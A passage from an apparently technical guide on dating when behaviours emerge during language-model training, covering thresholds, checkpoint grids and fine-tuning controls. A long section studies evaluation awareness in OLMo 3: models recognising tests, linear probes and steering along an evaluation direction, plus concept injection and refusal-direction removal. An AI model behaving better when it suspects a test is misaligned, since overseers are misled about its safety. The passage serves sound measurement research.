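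If the weights were moving back and forth around a stable solution, averaging several checkpoints should cancel the movement. Wen and colleagues merged five consecutive checkpoints from the swinging part of the curve, which reduced the swings but did not remove them. This result is evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, but they report it only for the tests with answers in sequence.

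These checks make a good case that the swings are real, but their cause is less certain. Wen and colleagues think that general methods and shallow patterns compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determines which prevails. In support, they continued training one checkpoint on data chosen to favour either pattern-matching or real calculation. The score on the arithmetic test settled in the intended direction, but this was a small experiment on one test. They first published the work as a project page in May 2026, which described the two modes as different algorithms run by different circuits. The September 2026 paper drops that description, which is sensible because nearly all the evidence concerns the models' outputs. No other group appears to have published a replication yet.

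Scores on different tasks did not rise and fall together. When the prompt reversed the labels, so that positive reviews counted as negative, scores on two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints. Scores on film reviews and on topic classification were almost unrelated. A checkpoint that has lost one ability may still have a similar one, so a researcher cannot substitute one test for another.

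### How to test for a behaviour that did not last

When the final checkpoint fails, researchers should test a coarse grid of checkpoints from the whole run before they call the behaviour absent. The grid should include some early checkpoints, because Li and Sreedhar's peaks came early, but it can still miss a short appearance. Suppose the model meets the criterion for a single stretch of w steps, which is equally likely to fall anywhere, and the tests are d steps apart. If w is smaller than d, the chance that a test lands in the stretch is w/d. Tests 20,000 steps apart therefore have a one in four chance of finding a stretch of 5,000 steps. It is more accurate to report that the behaviour was absent at every checkpoint tested, and to give the spacing, than to say that it never appeared.

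Any peak then needs to be confirmed, because the highest of many noisy scores is probably high partly by luck, and each extra test adds another chance of crossing the threshold by accident. Researchers can hold back some test items and use them to retest the peak checkpoint and its neighbours. Any examples in the prompt should also be new. A real peak may be too short to appear at the neighbouring checkpoints, so low scores there are no reason to discard a peak that the new items confirm.

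For a confirmed behaviour, three dates describe the curve better than one:

- Onset: T, as defined earlier.
- Peak: the step with the highest score, which does not depend on c.
- Loss: the first step from which the score stays below c until the end of the run. In symbols, D = min { t : s(u) < c for all u from t to t_K }.

The tests give only intervals for T and D. Suppose a model fails at step 10,000, passes at 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000, and fails at 50,000 and every later test. Its onset lies between steps 10,000 and 20,000 and its loss between steps 40,000 and 50,000, provided the score did not cross the threshold and cross back between two tests. The behaviour then lasted for at least 20,000 steps and at most 40,000. If the model still passes at the end, D is right-censored, as it was in the 2022 experiments on in-context learning.

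Three dates are not enough to describe curves like those of OLMo 3, because the first onset and the final loss leave out everything in between. For these curves, it is better to publish the whole curve and list each crossing. The binary search that Baherwani and colleagues used for copying also fails on them.

A behaviour's onset and loss need separate dates partly because they can have different causes. In the two-layer model that Singh and colleagues analysed, in-context learning appeared when the second layer formed and faded when the first layer changed. A researcher studying why the ability disappeared would learn little from the checkpoints around its onset.

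Testing only the final checkpoint also biases any comparison between behaviours, because it selects those that last. A 70% threshold at that checkpoint would exclude all three of Li and Sreedhar's short-lived abilities. A study of the order in which models learn behaviours would then miss some of the earliest peaks.

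## What to do when the final pretraining checkpoint does not show the behaviour

If a behaviour is missing from the last pretraining checkpoint and from a coarse grid of earlier ones, researchers have five options. Each would date a different event, so researchers who switch from one to another need to report the switch.

| Option | What an onset would then date |
|---|---|
| Change the elicitation | The first checkpoint that shows the behaviour with the new prompt, or after a fixed amount of fine-tuning |
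| Measure an internal representation | The first checkpoint that encodes the relevant distinction, whether or not it affects the output |
| Test the post-training checkpoints | The behaviour's appearance in a later stage, with different data and a different objective |
| Try a larger model | The onset in that model, not in the original run |
| Stop and report absence | Nothing, because the result is only a lower bound |

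### Evaluation awareness at the end of pretraining

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters for safety because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) looked for the point in training at which a 32-billion-parameter model began to mention in its written reasoning that it might be facing a test. They were following up a finding by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that OLMo 3.1 voiced evaluation awareness about twice as often as OLMo 3, although OLMo 3.1 differs only in having had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

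The test used 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks: 100 each from Fortress, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmfulQA, and 44 from AgentHarm. They include plainly harmful requests, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and harmful tasks for an agent. Each checkpoint answered every prompt eight times, giving 3,552 responses per checkpoint. A second language model judged the reasoning and counted a response if it could quote a passage in which the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

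Bharadwaj and Kirk tested five pretraining checkpoints, from step 0 to step 656,000. At the last one, only about 1.2% of the chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) mentioned an evaluation.

Early checkpoints often failed to produce reasoning in the expected format at all. The share of responses with a marker closing the reasoning rose from 0% at the start of pretraining to 68% at the end. This makes the choice of denominator important. Let N be the number of responses, R the number with usable reasoning, and V the number that voice evaluation awareness. Then

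V/N = (V/R) · (R/N)

Suppose the rate among usable responses, V/R, stays at 1% while the usable share, R/N, rises from 10% to 68%. The rate among all responses, V/N, would then rise nearly sevenfold, from 0.1% to 0.68%, even though the model had only learned the format.

Dividing by R avoids this, but at step 0 there are no usable responses, so the rate is undefined, not zero. Soon afterwards it depends on a few responses, perhaps to unusually easy prompts. It is best to report both rates together with R/N, as Bharadwaj and Kirk do. Their figures suggest that format was not the main obstacle by the end of pretraining, because around 2,400 responses had usable reasoning and only about 29 of those mentioned an evaluation.

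### Changing the elicitation

The easiest change is a new prompt. Researchers can add worked examples or give a base model (one with no training after pretraining) a multiple-choice version of the task, which removes the need for long reasoning. If no prompt works, they can fine-tune each checkpoint on the task and then test it.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* shows what this does to an onset. The team took checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models and compared worked examples in the prompt with fine-tuning, on four benchmarks. They described each curve with a simple function of the pretraining loss L:

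score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

The score stays at a floor, B, until the loss falls to E, and then rises in a straight line. Because loss falls during training, a higher E means an earlier onset. Fine-tuning raised E, and more fine-tuning data raised it further, roughly as

E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. A behaviour that never appears under prompting may therefore have an onset after fine-tuning. That onset has no fixed date, however, because it moves with D.

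The same curve can estimate the onset with the original prompt. All the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored close to chance with worked examples, so their prompted onset was right-censored. The team fitted the function to the fine-tuned versions and extrapolated D down to the number of examples in the prompt. On all four benchmarks, the predicted E was within 0.1 nats of the value they found in the larger models. The method could predict onset in models trained with up to about four times the compute on general knowledge and school mathematics, but only about twice the compute on the other two benchmarks.

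Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned checkpoints from across the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an earlier and smaller model, on up to 6,000 examples per task. When they prompted the checkpoints with four worked examples and no fine-tuning, scores on some tasks rose early and levelled off, while scores on others, including summarising news articles and judging whether one sentence follows from another, did not improve during pretraining. Fine-tuning helped most on this second group. They also found that further pretraining could improve a model in ways that appeared only after fine-tuning, so flat scores under prompting do not prove that nothing relevant was changing.

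Both papers date from 2024, but the method is still in use. The developers of ZGCM-1 used it in 2026 to compare the stages of their training run, as described earlier.

### Controls for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may teach the behaviour instead of revealing it. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* leaves open whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that was already there. Controls can rule out some explanations.

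Every checkpoint should get the same fine-tuning examples, number of passes and settings. Any difference between checkpoints must then come from their pretraining, even if the fine-tuning taught part of the behaviour. But this comparison cannot show whether a checkpoint already had the behaviour or had only become quick to learn it, so the onset is best described as the first checkpoint that shows the behaviour after fine-tuning on D examples.

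Fine-tuning a very early checkpoint gives a baseline for how much the fine-tuning can teach a model that has learned almost nothing in pretraining. On the school mathematics benchmark, for example, a model that always gave the most common answer in the training data would score 2.6%, so a threshold below that would count a learned guess as emergence. The checkpoint from step 0 can set the baseline too low, because a model with random weights may not learn any language task from a few thousand examples. The comparison is fairer if it also includes a checkpoint that writes fluent text but comes well before the suspected onset.

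Held-out tasks test whether the fine-tuned model learned something broader than its training examples. Sun and Dredze tested their models on related datasets from other sources. Fine-tuning on one set of sentence pairs improved performance on other tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but fine-tuning on one set of paraphrases made the model worse at other paraphrase tests. After fine-tuning, early checkpoints did well only if the test used the same format as the training examples, while later ones could also follow a plainly worded instruction. A held-out test should therefore change the wording as well as the items.

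Fine-tuning can also hide a behaviour. In the same study, models fine-tuned on classification tasks scored on average 61.4% lower on tasks that required longer text than the same checkpoints without fine-tuning. A failure after fine-tuning is therefore not conclusive either, and researchers should keep the scores from before fine-tuning.

Equal fine-tuning also helps with a separate problem, training on the test task. Developers increasingly train on data that resembles popular benchmarks, which is different from training on the test questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that training on such data can make one model family look better than another. They recommend fine-tuning all models on the same task data before comparing them. They also found that apparent emergence with scale gradually disappeared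 as models trained on the test task.

The same thing could happen between checkpoints of one run. Midtraining data often includes mathematics problems and question answering, so a jump on a mathematics benchmark may partly come from practice with that kind of question. If researchers fine-tune all the checkpoints on similar questions and the jump shrinks, practice probably explains part of the jump. If it stays the same size, the new data probably did more than familiarise the model with the test.

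### Measuring an internal representation

Researchers can also check whether a model's activations (its internal values while processing a prompt) contain information that the behaviour would need. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this for evaluation awareness in OLMo 3 and three other model families, in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They used a linear probe, which reads a quantity from the activations by projecting them onto one direction.

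To find the direction, they took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues (2025). The two prompts in each pair were alike except that one described a real user and the other an evaluation. If a(x) is the activation at the last token of prompt x in a given layer, the direction is the average difference

v = (1/16) Σ (a(x_user) − a(x_evaluation))

and the probe's score for a new prompt is a(x) · v / ‖v‖. A lower score means that the prompt looks more like an evaluation.

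They then tested the probe on real user conversations and on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random evaluation prompt as more evaluation-like than a random user prompt. Guessing gives 0.5. At its best layer, the probe scored above 0.7 in every model they tested, including the base versions of OLMo 3, which hardly ever mention evaluations.

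The representation and the behaviour can therefore appear at different times in training. In OLMo 3, a probe could read the distinction by the end of pretraining, but the model began to voice awareness more often only afterwards. Heidari and colleagues did not test earlier pretraining checkpoints, so their result gives only an upper bound on when the representation formed. Running the probe on the whole series of checkpoints would narrow down that time.

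The model may not use the distinction that the probe detects, and that distinction may not be about evaluation. The MASK prompts differ from real conversations in topic, style and length. The matched pairs make it less likely that the probe depends on those differences, and random directions scored close to 0.5, but neither check rules out that the probe partly detects the style of a benchmark. The score of 0.7 is also the best from many layers, and several layers in the OLMo models scored below chance.

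The probe also poorly predicted which responses would mention an evaluation. Across prompts, the correlation between its score and voiced awareness stayed below 0.19 in absolute value, about the same as for random directions. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction, towards the evaluation side, made models mention evaluations more, by about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 3 in the finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and 0.2 points in the 32-billion one. So the direction can influence the behaviour, but the point in training when it appears is a poor guide to when the behaviour appears.

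The direction also changes during training. Directions from the three post-training stages were almost identical (cosine similarity of at least 0.998), but their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. Researchers who follow a representation through training should therefore fit a new probe at each checkpoint, because an old one could fail when only the direction has changed. This also applies to persona vectors, which are directions for character traits.

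### Following evaluation awareness through post-training

If the behaviour is still missing, the next place to look is post-training. OLMo 3's post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning.

Bharadwaj and Kirk found that voiced evaluation awareness was already common during supervised fine-tuning and declined slightly over that stage. It fell sharply at the one available DPO checkpoint and rose again during reinforcement learning. They tested ten reinforcement learning checkpoints of OLMo 3.1, from step 50 to step 2,300. Over those steps, the rate grew by about 1.5 times on average and by 2 to 2.5 times on Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic prompts. The rate fluctuated as it grew, with rises and falls at similar steps on all five benchmarks.

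The training data are the best explanation for the first change. Bharadwaj and Kirk found 6,735 safety prompts that appeared in both the supervised and the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter model. The demonstrations came from another model, DeepSeek-R1, and 21% of them contained expressions of evaluation awareness. The 7-billion-parameter model was probably imitating them. If so, the point at which the behaviour emerged mostly reflects when those demonstrations entered training.

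The fall after DPO is harder to explain. Among the same prompts, 8% of the preferred responses voiced awareness and 1.6% of the rejected ones did. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the rate fell because 8% is still lower than 21%. But DPO does not simply imitate the preferred response. It minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ] )

where y_w and y_l are the preferred and rejected responses to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss depends on the contrast between the two responses. On its own, a feature that is more common in preferred responses should therefore become more likely, however rare it is overall. Something else that differs between the responses may have caused the fall.

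Heidari and colleagues tested the same stages with 1,000 MASK prompts and three responses to each. Their main judge counted only reasoning about being tested or observed and chose the lower score when in doubt. A second version scored awareness from 0 to 100 without these instructions. The table gives the percentage of responses that scored above zero.

| Stage | 7B, strict judge | 7B, loose judge | 32B, strict judge | 32B, loose judge |
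|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 9.2 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7 | 66.8 | 3.4 | 63.9 |
| DPO | 2.5 | 58.4 | 3.8 | 56.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 | 57.6 | 6.1 | 59.8 |

Most of the sudden rise in awareness that the loose judge finds during supervised fine-tuning is false. Heidari and colleagues read 80 responses that the loose judge had scored at 75 or more and the strict judge at zero. Only four explicitly mentioned an evaluation. The others mostly discussed the role or instructions given in the prompt.

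Like Bharadwaj and Kirk's results, the strict scores show that awareness was rare in the base model and, at 32 billion parameters, grew during reinforcement learning. They do not show the sharp fall after DPO that Bharadwaj and Kirk found in the larger model. The two studies used different prompts and judges, so that fall may be specific to the safety benchmarks.

Neither comparison shows exactly when the first rise began. The five pretraining checkpoints that Bharadwaj and Kirk tested all come before midtraining and training on long documents. If awareness grew in either of those stages, comparing pretraining with supervised fine-tuning would wrongly attribute that growth to fine-tuning. Researchers should therefore test checkpoints from both stages before they attribute the whole rise to the fine-tuning demonstrations. *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, a set of models from cbai-eval-awareness on Hugging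 Face, reproduces the first 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning, with a checkpoint every 25 steps.

Mentioning an evaluation and behaving differently because of it are also separate behaviours. To study the second, Bharadwaj and Kirk compared responses to the same Fortress question, because some questions attract both suspicion and refusals, which would distort a comparison across questions. The difference in refusals between responses that voiced awareness of being evaluated and those that did not seemed to grow during reinforcement learning, but it varied a lot between checkpoints, so the evidence for an onset of the second behaviour is much weaker.

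The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* cites some evidence of a similar rise in a commercial model. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 found that voiced awareness increased during training. But Bharadwaj and Kirk warn that OLMo's training differs considerably from that of leading models, so changes may not occur in the same order in those models.

### Detecting injected concepts

The second behaviour is a model's ability to report that researchers have altered its internal activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested this by adding a vector for a concept, such as bread, to the activations in one layer. The researchers told the model that they would inject a thought on half the trials and asked whether it detected one.

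In the base version of Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter Google model, the answer was yes on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one, so the model was not detecting the injections. A study that counted only correct detections would have wrongly reported that the ability was present at the end of pretraining. The score therefore has to be the detection rate minus the false alarm rate.

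In OLMo-3.1-32B, the base model also gave many false alarms. After supervised fine-tuning, the model claimed to detect a thought 11.5 percentage points less often when one had been injected than when none had. After DPO, it did so 9.8 points more often when one had been injected, and false alarms had fallen to about zero. The model both detected the injection and named the concept on only 1.7% of trials after supervised fine-tuning and 3.5% after DPO. The team tested only the checkpoint at the end of each stage, so the onset of detection can be placed only somewhere within DPO.

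The team then retrained the supervised checkpoint in different ways on 5,000 preference pairs. Ordinary DPO gave a difference of +14.4 points, randomly swapping the preferred and rejected responses gave +0.6, and imitating only the preferred responses gave −13.5. Something about learning from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses therefore produced the ability. The pairs did not have to be about introspection, since training only on multilingual data gave +14.9 points and training only on code gave +8.3.

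This result complicates the use of fine-tuning as elicitation. If unrelated training can produce a behaviour, success on held-out test items is not enough to show that the checkpoint already had it. It would help to train other copies of each checkpoint for the same amount on unrelated data, or on shuffled labels, and see whether the behaviour still appears. The strength of the training also matters. In the DPO experiment, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the difference from +14.4 points to −0.3.

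Applying DPO to the base OLMo model gave +8.4 points, but this does not show that the base model had a hidden ability to detect injections. In Gemma, the team found the components responsible for detection in the post-trained model but no sign of the same arrangement in the base model.

The evidence for a hidden ability is stronger in the finished Gemma model. Removing the internal direction associated with refusing requests, without any training on the detection task, raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Training a single added vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in that training, without increasing false alarms. Such small changes are unlikely to have created the whole ability, so ordinary prompting had probably understated it.

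### Recognising its own text

The third behaviour is a model's implicit recognition of its own writing. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured it through the model's uncertainty about the next token. If p_v is the probability of token v, that uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σ p_v log p_v

Researchers compared a model's entropy while reading its own responses with its entropy while reading other models' responses to the same 20 questions. Lower entropy on its own text suggests that the model treats that text differently.

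The effect in OLMo-3-32B changed at every stage:

- Base: there was essentially no difference between its own text and other text.
- Supervised fine-tuning: entropy was lower on its own text, but only when the text appeared as the assistant's turn in a conversation. In the user's turn, or with no conversation format, it was higher.
- DPO: entropy was lower on its own text in all three formats.
- Reinforcement learning: the difference grew in all three, most of all outside the assistant's turn.

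The onset therefore depends on the test format. The behaviour first appears during supervised fine-tuning if the text is in the assistant's turn, but during DPO if the researchers present it as plain text.

Each checkpoint read its own text, so the text changed along with the model. If post-training makes a model's writing more predictable, its entropy on that writing could fall without the model recognising the text as its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey addressed this for five finished models from different families by having each model read its own responses and all the others'. Each had its lowest entropy on its own responses. Having every OLMo checkpoint read every other checkpoint's text would extend that control to the training stages.

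This onset also doesn't show when a model becomes able to say whether a text is its own. When the team tested whether Llama-3.1-70B could report that researchers had written the beginning of its response, they found that the report relied on different internal information from the entropy effect. They also found that a beginning written by researchers raises the model's entropy when it differs from what the model would have written. Researchers sometimes write the start of a response to help a checkpoint perform a task, and this result suggests that doing so may affect base and post-trained checkpoints differently.

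### Trying a larger model

If post-training does not produce the behaviour either, or is not relevant to the question, a larger model may show it. The recognition effect was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models of about 70 billion. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that evaluation awareness, measured layer by layer inside the model, also increases with size across several model families.

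Using a larger model helps less when the behaviour is voiced awareness. In the tests by Heidari and colleagues, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B showed it at nearly the same rate (5.4% and 5.3%), and the largest model in the study had the lowest rate, at 0.17%. Before starting a larger run, researchers should therefore check that the evidence for an effect of size concerns the behaviour whose emergence they want to date.

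Fine-tuning can give a rough estimate of how large a model must be to show the behaviour. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* tried this with LLaMA 2 on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that even the 70-billion-parameter model almost always failed. It predicted that the ability would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check the prediction, because Meta had not released a LLaMA 2 model of that size.

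Studying when the behaviour emerges in a larger model requires a series of checkpoints from that model, ideally trained on the same data and with the same method as the smaller one. The step at which the behaviour appears in the larger model cannot be used as the onset for the smaller one. If a project has released models of the original size trained from several seeds, testing those first takes less compute.

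### Reporting absence

Researchers can also stop and report that the behaviour did not appear. The report should name the checkpoints, prompts and fine-tuning they tried, and give the number of usable responses. It should also give an upper limit on how often the behaviour could have occurred. If none of n independent responses shows it, the 95% upper limit p satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. With 200 independent responses and no positive ones, the true rate could still be about 1.5%. Repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent, so the 3,552 responses per checkpoint in the OLMo 3 study carry less information than their number suggests.

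Researchers should decide in advance which methods to try and when to stop, because each new prompt or judge adds another chance of a false positive. If one method succeeds, they should confirm the result on new items, as they would for a peak, and still publish the failures. Reporting that a behaviour was absent with four worked examples but present after fine-tuning on 6,000 is more useful than reporting either finding alone.

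## Deciding what score counts as emergence

To date an onset, researchers need a criterion, a rule that turns each test score into a yes or a no. The fixed threshold c is one such criterion, and others can give very different dates for the same scores.

Here is an invented example. Eight checkpoints from one run take a test of 400 questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25%.

| Step | 1k | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 143k |
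|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 25% | 30% | 29% | 41% | 58% | 66% | 70% | 71% |

For a model that guesses, the score has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 400), or about 2.2 percentage points. Four sensible rules give four different onsets:

| Rule | Score needed | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard errors above chance | 29.3% | 2k |
| The same score at two tests in a row | 29.3% | 8k |
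| Halfway from chance to the final score | 48% | 16k |
| A fixed score of 60% | 60% | 32k |

The latest of these dates comes after 16 times as many training steps as the earliest. Noise explains part of the gap, because the 30% at step 2k may well have been luck. The rest comes from different views of how much ability counts as emergence. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the others, it scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average. A model that scores 41% would then know about 21% of the answers, and one that scores 60% would know about 47%.

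A small change in the threshold's wording, from "halfway from chance to the final score" (48%) to "half the final score" (35.5%), would also move the onset from 16k back to 8k.

### The rules in use

In the table below, g is the score from guessing, n is the number of test items, z is a number of standard errors, α is a fraction such as one half, and y* is the right answer.

| Rule | Condition | In its favour | Main weakness |
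|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | s(t) ≥ c | Means the same in every run | The choice of c is partly arbitrary |
| Margin above chance | s(t) ≥ g + z√(g(1 − g)/n) | Picks up the first signs of ability | Depends on the size of the test |
| Share of the run's own best (or final) score | s(t) ≥ g + α(s_best − g) | Allows for runs that end at different levels | Gives a date even if nothing emerged |
| Point on a fitted curve | t is the curve's midpoint, steepest point or first bend | Uses every test, so one noisy score matters less | Depends on the assumed shape |
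| Correct top answer on one item | p_t(y*) > p_t(y) for every other y | Needs no threshold | Depends on the item |

The best evidence for using a fixed threshold comes from *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, which tracked 91 small tasks, such as turning a word into its plural, in models from four families. For each pair of models, it compared the order in which the tasks emerged. When the threshold was fixed at 50% accuracy, the average rank correlation was 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. When the threshold was half of each model's own best score, the correlation was only 0.53.

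The paper's explanation is that a weak model's best score is low, so the model can reach a given fraction of it early without being able to do the task. The treatment of absent behaviours probably also contributes. Tasks whose scores never reach a fixed threshold tie for last place in the order, so if two models fail the same hard tasks, their orders match on those tasks. A relative threshold gives those tasks emergence dates, which may be mostly noise.

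A fixed threshold also has to be well above chance on every task. Some of the 91 tasks are true-or-false questions, where guessing gets about half right, so a 50% threshold is too low. The paper's main analysis uses 80%.

A threshold set a fixed number of standard errors above chance is useful when researchers want the earliest sign of a behaviour, but it falls as the test gets longer. With 400 four-option questions, two standard errors above chance is 29.3%, and with 10,000 it is 25.9%. Two teams could therefore report different onsets for the same run only because one used a longer test.

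Rules based on a fitted curve also differ. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits three straight segments to each curve and takes the point where the first two meet as the onset, which marks the start of the rise. Other researchers use the steepest point, which usually comes later. Either date is acceptable, but a study that compares one with the other will find a delay caused by the difference between the rules.

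Baherwani and colleagues used the single-item rule for copying. It suits studies that compare the model just before and just after a change, because the change is in one answer to one prompt.

### Relative cutoffs and absent behaviours

A relative cutoff produces an onset date even for a run that never shows the behaviour. If chance is 25% and the score varies only between 25% and 27%, the halfway point between chance and the best score is 26%, so the first checkpoint to reach 26% is counted as the onset. On the 400-question test, that is only four more correct answers than guessing gives on average, a difference of less than half a standard error.

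Fitted curves have the same problem. Fitting a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) or three straight segments to pure noise will still produce a midpoint or joins.

Relative cutoffs also depend heavily on one or two checkpoints. A single outlier can shift the estimated date of emergence, as happened in one Pythia suite in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. Basing the cutoff on the final score is no more reliable if the behaviour fades, because a cutoff halfway to a low final score may be close to chance.

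Researchers who need a relative cutoff can first check that the run meets a fixed criterion at some point in training, and calculate the relative onset only if it does. Otherwise they record the run as having no onset.

### Chang and Bergen's age of acquisition

Psychologists often define a word's age of acquisition as the age at which 50% of children say it. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) adapted this definition to date when language models acquire words, for 611 words taken from a checklist that parents use to report their children's vocabulary.

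They trained four models for a million steps each: GPT-2, BERT and two LSTMs, an older type of network. They tested each model at 208 checkpoints, more of them early in training than late. At each checkpoint, the model had to predict the word in up to 512 sentence pairs that it had not seen in training. The score was the average surprisal,

S = −log₂ P(w)

where P(w) is the probability that the model gives to the right word. Surprisal is measured in bits, and lower is better.

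Chang and Bergen then fitted a sigmoid to each word's surprisal over training. They placed the cutoff halfway between the surprisal from random guessing and the lowest that the model reached for that word:

c_w = (S_chance + S_min) / 2

A word's age of acquisition is the log₁₀ of the training step at which its fitted surprisal curve crosses a cutoff, c_w. With about 30,000 tokens in the vocabulary, guessing at random gives a surprisal of 14.9 bits. One of the LSTMs reached a minimum of 4.4 bits for the word "for", so the cutoff, halfway between the two values, was about 9.7 bits.

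The midpoint of the fitted sigmoid would have been a simpler cutoff, but it can give absurd results. For the word "for", the best-fitting sigmoid had an upper end at 156,753.5 bits, far above anything the model could produce, and its midpoint fell at step 10^−9.6, before the first training step. Chang and Bergen's cutoff avoids this because both of its reference points are surprisals that a model can have.

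With a cutoff of 9.7 bits of surprisal, though, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 800, very common words can count as acquired before the model uses any context. A model that knew only how common each word is would give a word that makes up 1% of the text a surprisal of 6.6 bits, already below the cutoff.

This may be one reason word frequency alone explained 91% to 94% of the variation in the models' ages of acquisition, compared with about 1% in children. Chang and Bergen attribute the difference to children also learning from what they see, do and share with other people, and both explanations could be true.

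The cutoff is relative, so the onset also depends on how well the model eventually learns the word. Age of acquisition and minimum surprisal correlated at 0.88 to 0.92, but only at 0.22 to 0.46 after adjustment for word frequency. The finished model is therefore a poor guide to when it learned a word.

### Why later work used two sigmoids

A sigmoid falls once and then levels off, but many of Chang and Bergen's surprisal curves fell twice. Early in training, the models moved towards predicting each word at its overall frequency. They learned to predict it from context only later. For a rare word such as "lollipop", the early stage raised surprisal above the level of random guessing.

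Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, saw the same plateau between the two stages and concluded that a single sigmoid was unreliable. They used two. One way to write such a curve, with x = log₁₀ t and σ for the logistic function, is

S(x) = S₀ − a₁σ(k₁(x − x₁)) − a₂σ(k₂(x − x₂))

where the first term in σ describes the fall to the plateau and the other describes the fall from it. The fitted plateaus closely matched the surprisals expected from word frequency alone, which supports the choice of two curves.

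Ma and colleagues also averaged the age of acquisition over ten cutoffs, from 50% to 95% of the way to the minimum. Their results show how misleading a single cutoff can be. They compared two ways of training a small GPT-2 model with help from a teacher model. The student model received the teacher's continuations of sentences in both, and in one it also wrote its own.

On one set of words, the students that practised writing reached the 50% cutoff at about step 290, compared with step 460 for the others. Averaged over the ten cutoffs (on the log scale), they were slower, at about step 1,290 compared with 930. They were faster at the start and slower later, which neither a single cutoff nor the average alone would have shown.

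*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) still fits single sigmoids to GPT-2 models to measure how steeply knowledge of each word grows. If a curve plateaus in the middle, a single sigmoid tends to make the growth look more gradual than it was before or after the plateau, so it is worth plotting the fit over the scores.

### False crossings

A model that only guesses has about a 2.3% chance per test of scoring at least two standard errors above chance. Over m independent tests, the probability of at least one such false crossing is

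1 − (1 − 0.023)^m

The chance of at least one false crossing is 17% for eight tests and about 97% for the 154 checkpoints of a Pythia run, which would have three or four false crossings on average. A researcher who takes the first crossing as the onset would almost certainly report an onset in a run of that length even if nothing emerged.

To keep the risk of even one false crossing in 154 tests at 5%, the threshold needs a margin of about 3.4 standard errors instead of two. In the invented example, this raises the threshold to 32.4% and moves the onset from 2k to 8k.

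The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and are tested on the same questions, so a lucky score at one is likely to recur at the next. The 154 tests therefore give fewer than 154 separate chances of an error, and the true risk is below 97%. But false crossings also tend to come in clusters, which makes them look more convincing.

Some errors recur at every checkpoint. If a model always picks the first option and that option is right for 30% of the questions, it will score 30% throughout, even if it knows none of the answers. Shuffling the options for each question reduces this problem.

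Researchers can also estimate the threshold from the run itself. They keep all the model's answers, shuffle the answer key across the questions, and note the highest score any checkpoint gets. After a thousand shuffles, they can then set the threshold at the score that only 5% of these maxima exceed. This method accounts for the similarity between checkpoints and for a tendency to pick one option, as long as each shuffle uses the same key for every checkpoint.

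### Persistence rules and fresh items

A persistence rule requires the model to meet the criterion at r tests in a row:

T_r = min { t_k : s(t_k), s(t_{k+1}), …, s(t_{k+r−1}) ≥ c }

The onset is the first of those r tests. If the tests were independent, requiring two in a row would cut the risk of a false onset in 154 tests from 97% to about 8%, and requiring three would cut it to about 0.2%. The protection is weaker with real checkpoints. If a score that passes by luck has a 50% chance of passing again at the next test, requiring two in a row removes only half of the false crossings.

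Existing studies differ widely in how long they require a behaviour to last. One rule in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* requires 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row. The average correlation between models was 0.79 under this rule, compared with 0.86 under a rule that requires accuracy to cross 50% only once. Because the two rules also use different thresholds, this comparison does not isolate the effect of requiring the behaviour to last.

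In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, Rydel (2026) trained simple linear networks on invented facts and tested whether they could combine two relations into a third. He counted a rule as having emerged when, on ten tests in a row, the network answered every held-out question correctly and its predictions were close to the right positions by a continuous measure of distance. In two other experiments in the paper, he counted the first time the network crossed the threshold, without requiring it to stay there.

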